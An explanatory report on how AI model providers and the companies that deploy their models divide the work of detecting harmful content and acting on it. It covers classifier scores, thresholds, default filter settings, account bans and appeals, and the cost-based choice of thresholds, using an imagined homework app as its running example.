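# Separating harm detection from enforcement between AI providers and deployers

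## What does it mean to separate detecting harm from acting on it?

Companies that sell access to AI models often also supply tools that check text and images for harm and return a score, a label or an alert. In many cases the customer then decides whether to block the message, warn somebody or do nothing, so one organisation detects harm and another acts on it. This split occurs in chatbots, newspaper comment sections, school software and at least one social network.

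Suppose a small education company wants to offer a homework app that helps with essays and algebra. It cannot afford to train a language model, so it pays another firm for each request to use one. The firm that makes the model and offers it to others is the *provider*. The education company, which builds and runs a service that uses the model, is the *deployer*. (Legal definitions of these roles differ.) A fourteen-year-old who asks the app about *Romeo and Juliet* is the *end user*. She has probably never heard of the provider, which does not know her name.

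Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the education nonprofit Khan Academy, closely resembles this imaginary app. According to the Khan Academy help page *Why was my conversation with Khanmigo flagged?*, Khanmigo uses OpenAI technology to review conversations and flag messages that may not suit a learning environment. Some pupils get Khanmigo through their school district, which adds a third organisation to the chain. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, describes the same arrangement, in which companies build on models from other developers, but it did not record which company held which role in each incident.

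### One message, step by step

A pupil types into an app at ten in the evening that she doesn't see the point of being here any more. She may be in trouble, or she may be writing a speech for the character Juliet.

The app sends the message to the provider, where a classifier (a model that sorts content into categories) returns a number between 0 and 1 for each kind of harm. A score of 0.62 for self-harm, for example, is a *risk signal*, used here to mean any score, label, flag or alert indicating that content or conduct may be harmful. Nothing has happened to the message yet. In OpenAI's version, the language model still writes its answer as usual, and the company advises developers to check the scores before showing the answer to anyone.

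Next, the app's own software compares 0.62 with a rule the deployer wrote. The rule might be to show a helpline number and alert an adult above 0.5, and also to end the conversation above 0.9. Each cut-off is a *threshold*, the score above which a rule triggers an action. The action itself is *enforcement*, which can be a block, a warning, a human review, a suspended account or a report to the police.

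On Khanmigo, acting on a flag mostly means alerting an adult. According to Khan Academy's *What happens if my child or student's Khanmigo conversation gets flagged?*, a parent gets the alert if the child's access came through the parent. For a pupil with district access, the alert goes to the teacher who set the assignment or, outside an assignment, to the primary teachers of all the pupil's synced classes. Administrators get an email only if the flag passes a severity threshold and the district has opted in. Those emails clearly label serious issues, but alerts to teachers all have the same format, so an alert about our pupil's message may look the same as one about a swear word.

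Parents can also read flagged conversations in the child's chat history. Khan Academy does not store the images that pupils upload and instead sends the adult an AI-written description, so an adult who doubts a flag on an image has to judge it from that description.

Finally, the pupil may object to the flag if she was writing for Juliet. Khan Academy says in *Why did Khanmigo flag my conversation?* that its system sometimes flags appropriate content, and it invites anyone who suspects a mistake to contact its support team.

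### Two ways of being wrong

An alert about Juliet's speech would be a *false positive*, harmless content that the system flags. If the pupil had really been in trouble and the score had been 0.4, the rule would have done nothing. That would have been a *false negative*, harmful content that the system misses. Lowering the threshold catches more pupils in trouble but also flags more harmless passages like Juliet's speech. Raising it does the reverse, so reducing both kinds of error requires a better detector.

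Schools already have some experience with false alarms. Fortune (2025) published an Associated Press analysis of alerts from Gaggle, a program that monitors pupils' school accounts, in the Lawrence, Kansas, school district. Over ten months, Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 false alarms from homework. Pupils in trouble whom the software missed don't appear in a count of alerts, which is one reason false positives are much easier to document.

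Much of this comes from the *base rate*, the share of all content on a service that is harmful. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The estimate is provisional, and pupils may differ from ChatGPT's users, but suppose the homework app has the same rate and handles 100,000 messages a week. Fifty of those messages would contain such signs. A detector that catches 45 of them and wrongly flags only one harmless message in a hundred will still produce about 1,000 false alarms, because nearly all the messages are harmless. An adult who reviews the alerts will find that about one in 23 is real. OpenAI compares this to medical testing, where even a very accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

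A score is also easy to misread. Talk, a program for running newspaper comment sections, could use Perspective, a Google service that rates comments for toxicity. *Toxic Comments*, part of Coral Project's documentation for Talk, gives the default threshold as "0.8 or 80%". A reader whose comment exceeds the threshold is warned and can rephrase it, and if the new version still exceeds the threshold, it goes to a human moderator. But a score of 0.8 did not mean that 80% of comments with that score were toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, point out that Google scaled the scores against a data set in which half the comments were toxic, which is not the proportion a newspaper receives. A score that did match the real frequency of toxic comments would be *calibrated*.

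Even a calibrated score measures only how likely harm is, not how severe it would be. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for developers who use its Gemini models, compares the sentences "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might get the higher probability, though many people would call the second more severe. Google's adjustable filters block content based on the probability that it is harmful.

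### Five jobs that different organisations can hold

Handling a message involves five jobs: defining what counts as harm, detecting it, deciding what should follow, carrying out that decision, and being accountable for the result.

Harm has to be defined before any message arrives, and this step is easy to overlook. OpenAI's moderation models have categories such as harassment, self-harm and violence. Khan Academy's standard is whether a pupil could say something out loud in a classroom, and its list includes profanity, for which OpenAI has no category. A deployer that relied only on OpenAI's categories would be enforcing OpenAI's definition of harm. Since October 2025, developers have had another option. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a model that they can download and run themselves. It takes the developer's own policy and the content to be checked, and returns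 a judgement with its reasoning. A gaming forum, for example, could use it to find posts about cheating. Developers then decide "how, if at all," to use the result.

The social network Bluesky deliberately separates detecting from deciding. Independent services called labelers attach labels such as "Rude" or "Satire" to posts and accounts. The user's app then hides the post, blurs it or leaves it alone, depending on the labelers and settings the user has chosen. A user who disputes a label can appeal by sending the labeler a report, but Bluesky does not require labelers to accept reports, so for some labels there may be no one to hear an appeal.

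Deciding how to respond to harm can also be separate from carrying out the response. A school district may decide that every self-harm alert deserves a conversation with the pupil, but it needs staff who are free to have that conversation. Benjamin Boudreaux, an AI ethics researcher quoted in a Newsday report on school surveillance, argued that more alerts will not improve suicide prevention without the right number of mental health counselors.

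### Three arrangements

A provider can both detect harm and act on it. OpenAI comes close to doing all of this itself with ChatGPT, where it is both provider and deployer. *Our commitment to community safety* describes human review of flagged conversations, bans that extend to a user's other accounts, appeals against those bans and, in some cases, referral to the police. A provider can also act inside another company's product. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes classifiers that decline certain requests to its Claude models and return the policy area, such as cyber or biological harm, to the deployer. Legitimate security research can trigger them. The deployer can often send the same request to another Claude model, but otherwise it has to explain the empty reply to a customer, even though Anthropic made the decision.

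At the other end, the provider flags possible harm and leaves the response to the deployer. OpenAI's moderation service works this way. The company tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. The education company's system alone determines whether the pupil's message leads to a helpline number, an email to her teacher or nothing. If the company never wrote a rule for acting on the score, nobody will be alerted even if the provider's classifier scores her message correctly.

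Many services fall between the two. The provider sets a *mandatory floor*, a block that no deployer can turn off, and leaves the rest to the customer. Google lets developers adjust its filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content, since the maker of a violent video game may reasonably want looser limits than a school does, but it always blocks content that endangers children. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* also lists cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms that its fixed protections address. Similarly, users of Bluesky's own app cannot unsubscribe from its built-in moderation, and the company looks for illegal material on its infrastructure whatever the labelers do.

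### From comment sections to chatbots

The separation of detection from enforcement predates ChatGPT. On 23 February 2017 Jigsaw, an offshoot of Google, released Perspective, which scores comments for toxicity. Google left publishers to decide how to use the scores. Its launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, suggested that they might pass high-scoring comments to moderators, show writers their score as they typed, or let readers sort by toxicity. *Can Google AI spot and stop hate speech online?* (The Christian Science Monitor, 2017) noted that some people criticised such efforts as censorship. The New York Times tested an early version of Perspective. Its staff reviewed an average of 11,000 comments a day before publication, so it allowed comments on only about a tenth of its articles. Conversation AI, the research project behind the tool, advised against using it for automated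 moderation because the models made too many errors. Jigsaw (2021) reported 500 million requests a day by February 2021, but the service closes at the end of 2026. OpenAI took up the same idea on 10 August 2022 with a free "moderation endpoint", an address to which developers send text to learn whether it is sexual, hateful, violent or likely to promote self-harm. The announcement, *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), named education among the sensitive settings where the endpoint could make it possible to use AI.

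Google could not take down a comment on a newspaper's website, so it had little choice but to hand over a score. OpenAI, by contrast, made the model whose output its classifier was checking, so it could itself have blocked the text.

### Should the party that sees the danger also act?

In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) asks who should make the final decision. A provider knows its model best and may see a danger before any customer does. But it does not know the customer's contracts, local rules or chain of approval, and it does not bear the full consequences of a wrong decision, a combination Wang calls "authority without consequence". Wang would let providers withhold the most dangerous capabilities but give deployers the final say over particular actions, on the principle that whoever bears the consequences should decide.

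Wang's principle is plausible for the companies Wang has in mind, whose AI agents change production systems or send data to outsiders. It fits the homework app less well. If nobody reads the alert, the education company may lose a contract, but the pupil stands to lose far more. The app can also harm people who don't use it. A pupil might use it to write messages that torment a classmate who has never opened it. Such *spillover*, harm from a deployer's service to people outside it, is not rare. *WHOSE RISKS COUNT?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on AI incidents which found that the people harmed are often third parties, groups or society rather than the system's users. The classmate cannot change a threshold or switch to another provider. On Wang's principle the decision should be hers, but she has no way to make it. It falls instead to a provider that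 has the score but knows nothing about the school, or to a deployer that knows the school but also has a product to sell.

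## How do AI companies divide the work with their customers today?

Who decides about the pupil's message depends partly on settings that the homework company may never have looked at. If the company keeps each provider's default settings, Microsoft's filters will block anything they rate as moderately harmful or worse, Google's adjustable filters will stay off, and OpenAI will send no moderation scores. In all three cases, the model may still refuse some requests, because developers train their models to do that.

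### Scores that leave the answer alone

OpenAI provides moderation scores only when developers request them. Developers can send text or an image separately to the free moderation service, or add a setting to an ordinary request. With the setting, the model's reply comes with scores for both the user's message and the reply itself. The service has 13 categories, some of which subdivide a single harm. Self-harm, for example, is split into content that promotes or depicts it, statements by people that they are hurting themselves or intend to, and instructions. The homework app could therefore alert an adult when a pupil's message scores high on intent, and withhold a reply that scores high on instructions.

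OpenAI also returns a true or false flag for each category and for the content as a whole, and it sets the threshold at which a flag becomes true. It suggests starting with the overall flag and then looking at the scores. A deployer that acts on the flag alone is using OpenAI's threshold, though it still decides what to do about a flagged message.

Many chatbots show a reply word by word as the model writes it, but OpenAI sends the scores only once the whole reply exists, so an app that works this way shows the text before it receives the score. The app can instead make the pupil wait for the check, or it can show the reply at once and remove it if the score is bad. If the check fails and returns an error in place of scores, the deployer has to decide whether to show an unchecked reply.

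OpenAI notes that even a refusal or a careful, safety-minded answer can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. If the model talks to our pupil about suicide and gives her a helpline number, its reply might score high for self-harm. An app that blocked every flagged reply could then keep that number from her. This is a good reason for OpenAI's advice to treat scores as signals.

OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends the company's moderation service but accepts that developers may prefer to build their own filter. However, developers must never submit known child sexual abuse material, and only approved organisations can use a separate OpenAI classifier for detecting it in images.

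Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers a similar choice with more settings. Its Bedrock service rents out models from many companies, including Anthropic, Meta and Mistral, and a customer that wants filtering sets up a "guardrail". AWS has filters for sexual content, violence, hate, insults, misconduct and attempts to manipulate the model, and the customer sets the strength of each to none, low, medium or high. According to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the customer can then have the guardrail block the content, mask personal details such as names, or only report what it found. AWS suggests using the report-only option to test a guardrail. The homework company could run one this way for a month and count how many essays on *Romeo and Juliet* it would have blocked.

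AWS went further towards pure detection with the API it introduced in June, described in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026). The API returns numeric scores for severity and confidence, and the customer decides whether to block, pass, retry or log. With both scores, a deployer can write one rule for content that is probably harmful but mild, and another for content that is less certain to be harmful but would be very serious.

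Large customers may also want to limit this freedom for their own departments. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) introduced a way for a head office to enforce one guardrail on every account in the organisation. Departments can add their own safeguards, and Bedrock applies all of them together. A school district could use this to set a minimum for its schools. This works like a mandatory floor, except that the deployer sets it for itself.

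### Letting the deployer define harm

Deployers can replace the standard categories with their own policy if they use an *open-weight* classifier (one that anyone can download), such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard.

For the homework app, the policy might state that a pupil who speaks as a character in a play isn't at risk unless she also refers to her own life. If that rule produced too many alerts about *Hamlet*, the company could rewrite it the same afternoon without waiting for OpenAI to retrain the model. It could also run the model on its own computers, so that pupils' messages stayed there.

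The drawback is that the deployer has to specify every harm itself. OpenAI's standard self-harm categories include eating disorders, but a small education company writing its own policy might well leave them out, and the classifier would then have no instruction to look for them. The company also has to pay for the computers and find someone who can write and test the policy. Because OpenAI doesn't receive the messages, it can't notice problems, warn the deployer or cut anyone off. This arrangement gives the deployer the most control of any described here, but it is probably the least suitable for one that wants to think about safety as little as possible.

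### Filters that are off, and filters that need permission to turn off

Google's adjustable filters can enforce by blocking content, but the deployer normally has to turn them on. Google leaves them off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models because it considers those models safe enough for most uses without them. The deployer can set each filter to block content with a high probability of harm, a medium or high probability, or any probability above negligible. When a filter blocks a reply, the app receives an error with a reason code but not the reply itself. This protects the end user, but it also means the deployer can't read the reply to check whether the filter was right.

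Google also sells the same models to larger organisations through its cloud platform, with slightly different settings. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes two ways to avoid automatic blocking. "Off" returns no scores, while BLOCK_NONE still returns them so that customers can apply their own rules. Google doesn't make BLOCK_NONE available to every customer. A deployer that wants to receive scores and do its own enforcement may therefore need Google's permission, while one that doesn't want scores needs to do nothing.

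The cloud platform can also weigh severity. By default, filters set through the API block content when either its probability or its severity rating reaches the chosen level. Filters set in the web console consider only probability, so two teams could choose what looks like the same setting and block different things. Google Cloud's documentation is also inconsistent about the default level. One table still lists medium-and-above blocking, while the main text lists "off" for newer models. It would be sensible for a deployer to set every filter explicitly.

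Microsoft's Foundry platform, by contrast, sells access to models from OpenAI and others with Microsoft's own filters around them. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, these rate violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high in severity, and block medium and high by default. Any customer can choose to block low-severity content as well, or to block only high-severity content. A deployer using an OpenAI model can therefore have very different responsibilities depending on where it bought the model. OpenAI would leave the homework company to act on a score, whereas Microsoft's default filters would already have blocked the message.

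Microsoft has an equivalent of OpenAI's arrangement, called *annotate only*, in which the filters label content but don't block it. Customers need approval to use it for the four main harms or to switch the filters off. Only what Microsoft calls "managed customers" may apply, and the company isn't accepting new ones. These conditions come from the documentation for Foundry's older portal, but the 2026 rules are much the same. Microsoft still allows only approved customers to turn the filters off, and lets everyone else adjust the four main controls but not delete them. Annotation without blocking isn't available for AI agents.

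Bell (2026), in the Microsoft support forum post *Azure OpenAI API*, described a startup that processes sensitive data. The startup had set its filters to block only high-severity content, but one prompt was still blocked. The team could find nothing high-risk in it, removed everything that anyone might misconstrue, and was blocked again. It then applied for modified guardrails. Microsoft rejected the application in May 2026, giving the reason "Unmanaged", and said it was not accepting applications for managed status. This is one customer's account, and nobody else can see the prompt, but the refusal matches Microsoft's rules.

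Ordinary customers still get some signals, because Microsoft can also label content that falls below the blocking threshold. In effect, Microsoft blocks the most severe content and leaves the customer to decide what to do about the rest. For example, a deployer that blocks only high-severity content can still learn that a message was rated medium for self-harm and send it to a counsellor.

Microsoft's "low" filter setting is the strictest because it flags everything from low severity upwards, while "high" flags only the worst content. The overview in Microsoft's newer documentation reverses this, describing "low" as the "least restrictive" and "high" as the "most restrictive". A school that chose "high" because it wanted strict filtering would get the loosest setting on offer.

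### Blocks that come with the model

Where Anthropic's classifiers apply, deployers receive no score and can't adjust the threshold. Anthropic sorts the refusals into five groups: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and other breaches of its usage policy. The ban on help with building competing models comes from Anthropic's commercial terms, so protecting the public is not the only reason a provider keeps control over refusals.

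Anthropic's classifiers check every request to Claude Fable, the company's most capable generally available line of models. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* calls these safeguards "intentionally broad". They catch a large share of biology questions whose answers have both harmless and dangerous uses, and Anthropic advises against using Fable for professional biology research. The company says it is working to reduce false positives.

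The deployer decides what happens after a refusal. In Anthropic's own apps, a less capable Claude model usually takes over automatically, but a company that builds on Claude has to set this up. It can accept the replacement that Anthropic recommends for each kind of refusal or name up to three models from a permitted list, though Anthropic recommends no replacement for some refusals. If the homework company forgets to set this up, its pupils may see nothing, because the refusal arrives as a normal response with no text. An app that checks only for error messages won't detect it. Anthropic also charges for some refusals that produce no text, including those for biology, to discourage people from probing the safeguards at scale. According to Anthropic's own measurements, the categories it charges for have few false positives.

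These blocks remain in place when a deployer rents the model through a cloud provider. AWS shows Claude Fable 5 declining a request on Bedrock with an explanation that cites Anthropic's usage policy, not Amazon's. Amazon also runs its own checks, and says Bedrock looks for known child sexual abuse material, rejects it and reports it. AWS reserves the right to run automated abuse detection for both its own rules and those of the companies whose models it offers. A customer that doesn't configure a guardrail is therefore still subject to Amazon's rules and the model developer's. AWS concedes that such layers can't tell malicious intent from a legitimate need, such as that of police analysts who review threats or health workers who process notes from a crisis.

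| Service | What it detects | Who sets the threshold | Default | What the provider keeps for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 13 categories covering harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence | Deployer, or OpenAI if the deployer uses only the true-or-false flags | No scores unless the deployer asks; the model answers anyway | Biology, chemistry and cybersecurity checks; suspensions |
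| gpt-oss-safeguard | Whatever the deployer's policy describes | Deployer | No policy until the deployer writes one | No control over downloaded copies |
| Gemini API (Google) | Harassment, hate speech, sexual content, dangerous content, attempts to bypass filters | Deployer | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later | Fixed blocks on child-safety and other core harms |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | Harassment, hate speech, sexual content, dangerous content | Deployer | Off, with no ratings, for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later | Fixed blocks on child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal data; access to scores without blocking |
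| Microsoft Foundry | Violence, hate, sexual content, self-harm; optional extras | Deployer, between low and high | Blocks medium and high severity | Approval for annotate-only mode or for turning filters off |
| Bedrock Guardrails (AWS) | Sexual content, violence, hate, insults, misconduct, attempts to manipulate the model | Deployer | No guardrail until the customer sets one up | Rejecting and reporting known child sexual abuse material; possible abuse detection |
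| Claude classifiers (Anthropic) | Cyber and biological harm, building competing models, extracting reasoning, other policy breaches | Anthropic | On for current models; no replacement model unless the deployer sets one up | The block itself; warnings and bans |

Deployers with a good reason to want fewer restrictions can sometimes apply for them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* mentions verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences that give approved customers adjusted safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 goes further and doesn't have the classifiers that Claude Fable 5 has, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. OpenAI runs special access programmes in the same two fields. In all these cases, the provider judges the customer rather than each request. That seems reasonable when a vaccine laboratory and somebody who wants to cause an epidemic could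 send the same request. But it favours organisations that a provider already knows or can easily check, and Bell's startup was apparently neither.

### From a warning to a cut-off

Providers also watch for patterns in a customer's traffic and can cut off the customer's access based on what they find. OpenAI introduced checks of this kind for biology and chemistry with GPT-5. The company sorts requests by risk, and if a customer's requests repeatedly reach the high level, it returns an error and emails the customer a warning. If these requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI stops the customer's access to the model, and every request from the customer's app then fails. The deployer has no say in where the thresholds are set.

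One pupil who kept asking about nerve agents could cause every other pupil to lose access to the homework company's app.

OpenAI's remedy is the *safety identifier*, a code that the deployer attaches to each request so that OpenAI can tell end users apart without knowing who they are. OpenAI recommends making the code by hashing an email address or an internal user number. Hashing turns the same input into the same string of characters every time, and the string doesn't display the input. The education company can work out which pupil a code belongs to by hashing the addresses on its own list and comparing the results, while OpenAI sees only that the same code recurs.

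OpenAI can then act against a single user's identifier. At first it may hold back a reply while it runs more checks, and it sends nothing if the checks fail. When it is highly confident that the user has broken its rules, it blocks that identifier from its models entirely, while the deployer's other users keep their access. The deployer can have notices about warnings and blocks sent directly to its support or investigation staff. It still has to do some of the enforcement, because OpenAI relies on it to stop blocked users from returning under new accounts. A deployer that keeps sending violations can lose its own access even if it uses identifiers.

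OpenAI's cybersecurity checks work similarly and apply to models that the company rates as "High" or "Critical" for cybersecurity risk. According to *Cybersecurity checks*, suspicious activity above a threshold can lead to a temporary loss of access while OpenAI reviews it. The whole customer may lose access unless it provides user identifiers, in which case OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. OpenAI says that it is still adjusting these systems and that they will sometimes flag legitimate security work. Customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain face an additional check that can reject individual requests immediately, presumably because OpenAI has fewer records to review.

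Identifiers are optional, which is a little odd given how much depends on them. A deployer that doesn't send them saves some programming and avoids giving OpenAI a way to follow its users across requests. But its product may then be shut down because of a stranger's behaviour, so omitting them seems unwise for a service with many anonymous users.

Anthropic has a comparable range of penalties. If it suspects a violation, it may warn a customer, slow down or limit its access, suspend it or end the relationship. Triggering a real-time block doesn't by itself count as a violation. For companies that build on Claude, warnings depend on how much violating behaviour appears across all of a customer's traffic, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. Anthropic presumably treats a deployer with a million well-behaved users and a few hundred bad ones differently from one whose users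 are nearly all bad, but it doesn't give the thresholds in that document.

Anthropic also accepts identifiers but promises less in return than OpenAI, which describes when it will block one user instead of the whole customer. In *API Safeguards Tools*, Anthropic makes sending hashed identifiers optional and tells deployers that the identifiers help it "more precisely pinpoint violations". It also encourages deployers to do their own enforcement by warning, slowing down or suspending repeat violators, and it offers free additional filters to deployers who ask.

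Some deployers reach several providers through an intermediary, and can use the same code with all of them. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how the hosting company passes a deployer's code to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta in the format each expects. The code stays with the request if the gateway switches providers. Vercel tells its customers that any action by these providers will then target the individual user, which matches OpenAI's own description but goes further than what Anthropic itself commits to.

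A deployer can also break Anthropic's policy without having any malicious users. The policy requires public-facing chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and it has further rules for products that serve children. If a school used Claude to decide whether a pupil had cheated, a qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation would have to review it, and the school would have to tell the pupil that it had used AI. Anthropic expects the deployer to carry out these duties, which don't depend on classifier scores.

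As AI agents do more work unattended, OpenAI has also begun to alert deployers to activity such as possibly unintended data transfers, data access or destructive actions, as described in its *Retrieve a safety alert*.

### Getting a decision reversed

A customer that loses access by mistake can usually ask for it back. OpenAI directs customers restricted by its cybersecurity checks to its support team if they can't wait for the seven-day restriction to end. When it temporarily suspends an account, it includes an appeal link in the notice. Anthropic has an appeal form for banned accounts and a "Request a review" button for members of organisations it has put on hold. Companies that dispute a warning must email Anthropic.

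Few appeals against Anthropic's bans succeed. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 690,000 banned accounts, 35,000 appeals and about 1,000 overturned decisions for the first half of 2025, so roughly 3% of appeals succeeded. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, which uses later Anthropic figures, puts the success rate at about 3.3%. These low rates don't show that nearly all the bans were right, because most banned users never appealed and a reviewer who applies the same rules to the same evidence will tend to reach the same answer. The totals also combine companies that build on Claude with people who chat with it, so a deployer can't tell much from them about what to expect.

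A customer who appeals a warning may not learn what caused it. *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a warning its author received while using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, for what the author describes as ordinary business software. The author appealed and explained the project, but the reply didn't identify the prompt that had caused the warning, the rule it had broken or what to avoid in future. This is a single complaint, and a provider has some reason to be vague, since a precise explanation would also help people who want to get around the checks. But a deployer in the same position would have to fix a problem without knowing what it was.

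The pupil is in a weaker position than any of them. If OpenAI's biology checks wrongly block her identifier, she has to take it up with the homework company, because OpenAI doesn't know her name and can't contact her. The company can look into it and may well agree with her, but OpenAI says it currently can't unblock an individual identifier.

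## How does a deployer turn a score into a decision?

The homework company could set its thresholds at 0.5 and 0.9 because those numbers look sensible. It could also calculate them from how bad it thinks it is to stop a harmless message and how bad it is to miss a harmful one. It probably already has opinions about both.

### The cost rule

Suppose a calibrated classifier gives a message a probability p of being harmful. Call the cost of a false positive F and the cost of a false negative, or miss, M. If the company blocks the message, it makes a mistake only if the message is harmless, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p)F. If it lets the message through, the expected cost is pM. Blocking is cheaper when

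(1 − p)F < pM

and a little rearranging turns this into

p > F/(F + M).

Elkan (2001) showed in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that a single threshold can always represent how bad each outcome is in a two-way decision like this one. The company therefore only has to decide how many harmless messages it would wrongly stop to catch one harmful one, without putting a price on either mistake. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. In an example from *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021), a false positive is four times as bad as a miss, so the threshold is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8.

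Suppose two companies buy the same score, one for a story app for seven-year-olds and the other for a writing tool for crime novelists. A paragraph in which a detective finds a body in a bath gets 0.4 for violence. The children's company might consider a miss 19 times as bad as a wrongly blocked paragraph, since a child can read another story. Its threshold is then 1/(1 + 19), or 0.05, so it blocks the paragraph. Crime novelists need to write violent scenes, so if their company considers a wrong block four times as bad as a miss, its threshold is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, and it allows the paragraph. An older version of Google's safety guidance listed a screenplay-writing tool, a study aid for medical exams and an app for anti-harassment training among the products that might need looser filters.

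F and M are easy to get wrong. Strictly, F is how much worse it is to act on a harmless message than to leave it alone, and M is how much worse it is to ignore a harmful message than to act on it. Elkan criticised the costs published with a data set on German loans because they were measured from different baselines. They included a loss for turning away a good customer but none for turning away a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. M should also include harm to people outside the service, which a deployer may be tempted to leave out.

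Under this definition, M is close to zero if the alert about our pupil goes to an inbox that nobody opens, because sending it achieves nothing. A deployer following the rule would then send hardly any alerts. That calculation is correct, but the remedy is to have someone check the inbox.

### A threshold for each action

Blocking is one of several actions a deployer can take, and each has its own F and M. Here is how the homework company might think about messages that suggest self-harm, using invented values. M is the extra harm if a pupil is in trouble and the company doesn't take the action.

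| Action | F | M | Act when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a helpline number | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Email a teacher | 10 | 190 | 5% |
| Phone a parent that night | 100 | 400 | 20% |

If a pupil is writing lines for Juliet, seeing a helpline number will only puzzle her for a moment. A phone call could frighten her family and make her wary of the app, so the company should require more evidence before calling than before showing the number.

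Some actions may not be justified at any score. If ending a conversation leaves a pupil in trouble worse off than letting it continue, then ending it is wrong whether or not the flag is correct. Deployers therefore have good reason to reconsider any rule that ends a conversation about self-harm when the score reaches 0.9.

Another mild action, for public posts, is to show them to fewer people. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) suggests this as a way to limit exposure to hate speech while preserving free expression. OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, also mentions logging a result, sending the message elsewhere for handling and queuing it for human review.

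### The same classifier on two services

The cost rule uses the probability that a flagged message is harmful, which depends on how common harmful messages are on the service as well as on the classifier. A classifier might catch 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones. If 0.1% of a million messages are harmful, it would catch 900 of the 1,000 harmful messages and wrongly flag 19,980 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only 4.3% of its 20,880 flags would be correct.

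On a service where 5% of messages are harmful, the same classifier catches 45,000 of the 50,000 harmful messages and raises 19,000 false alarms, so 70% of its 64,000 flags are correct. It also misses 5,000 harmful messages, compared with 100 on the first service, so a deployer whose flags are mostly correct may still let many harmful messages through.

A deployer that receives only a yes-or-no flag can use these percentages as p in the cost rule. With a 5% threshold, the children's company should block on the flag alone at the higher base rate but not at the lower one. If not blocking at the lower rate seems reckless for a children's app, the company may have set M too low, or it could choose a milder response than a block.

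Low base rates are common. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that 0.29% of tweets on one day in September 2022 were hateful and 0.025% were violent hate speech. At those rates, about 12% of the imaginary classifier's flags for hate would be correct, and about 1% of its flags for violent hate speech.

The base rate is also the best available estimate of p when there is no score. By default, Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments* skips the toxicity check if Perspective takes longer than 300 milliseconds to score a comment. Under the cost rule, skipping the check is reasonable if toxic comments are rare, unless people learn how to make it time out.

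### Correcting a score for the true base rate

A deployer with numerical scores can have the same problem if the provider calibrated them on a different mix of content. Perspective is an example, because half the comments in its data set were toxic. An engineer at Jigsaw told VentureBeat, in *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity*, that "Perspective scores already represent probabilities". In a sense they did, but only for a newspaper where half the comments were toxic.

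If s is a score calibrated on an even split and b is the true base rate, the corrected probability is

p = sb / (sb + (1 − s)(1 − b)).

Suppose a message scores 0.9 on a service where 1% of messages are harmful. If harmful and harmless messages were equally common, nine out of ten messages with that score would be harmful, so a harmful message is nine times as likely as a harmless one to get it. But harmless messages outnumber harmful ones on this service by 99 to 1, so there are 99 harmless messages with this score for every 9 harmful ones. The chance that the message is harmful is therefore 9 in 108, or about 8%.

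This changes the meaning of thresholds already in use. Jigsaw told VentureBeat that most Perspective users, including the New York Times, set theirs between 0.7 and 0.9. If the score is read as a probability, a threshold of 0.8 implies that holding back a harmless comment is four times as bad as publishing a toxic one. But if a tenth of a newspaper's comments are toxic, a comment that scores 0.8 has about a 31% chance of being toxic, and the same threshold implies that publishing a toxic comment is more than twice as bad as holding back a harmless one. An editor could reasonably hold either view, but would probably want to know which one the threshold implies.

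For the homework app, the correction is large. If one message in 2,000 shows signs of suicidal thoughts, as in OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT, and the scores were calibrated on an even split of messages with and without those signs, the company's probability thresholds of 1%, 5% and 20% correspond to scores of about 0.95, 0.99 and 0.998. At a score of 0.5, the company would be emailing a teacher about a message that had a one in 2,000 chance of showing those signs.

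For this formula, Elkan assumes that the deployer's service and the calibration data differ only in their proportions of harmful and harmless messages. Harmful messages on the service must resemble those in the calibration data, and so must harmless ones. A homework app breaks this assumption when a class studies *Romeo and Juliet*, because its harmless messages then mention death far more often than those on most services. The corrected figure would still be too high.

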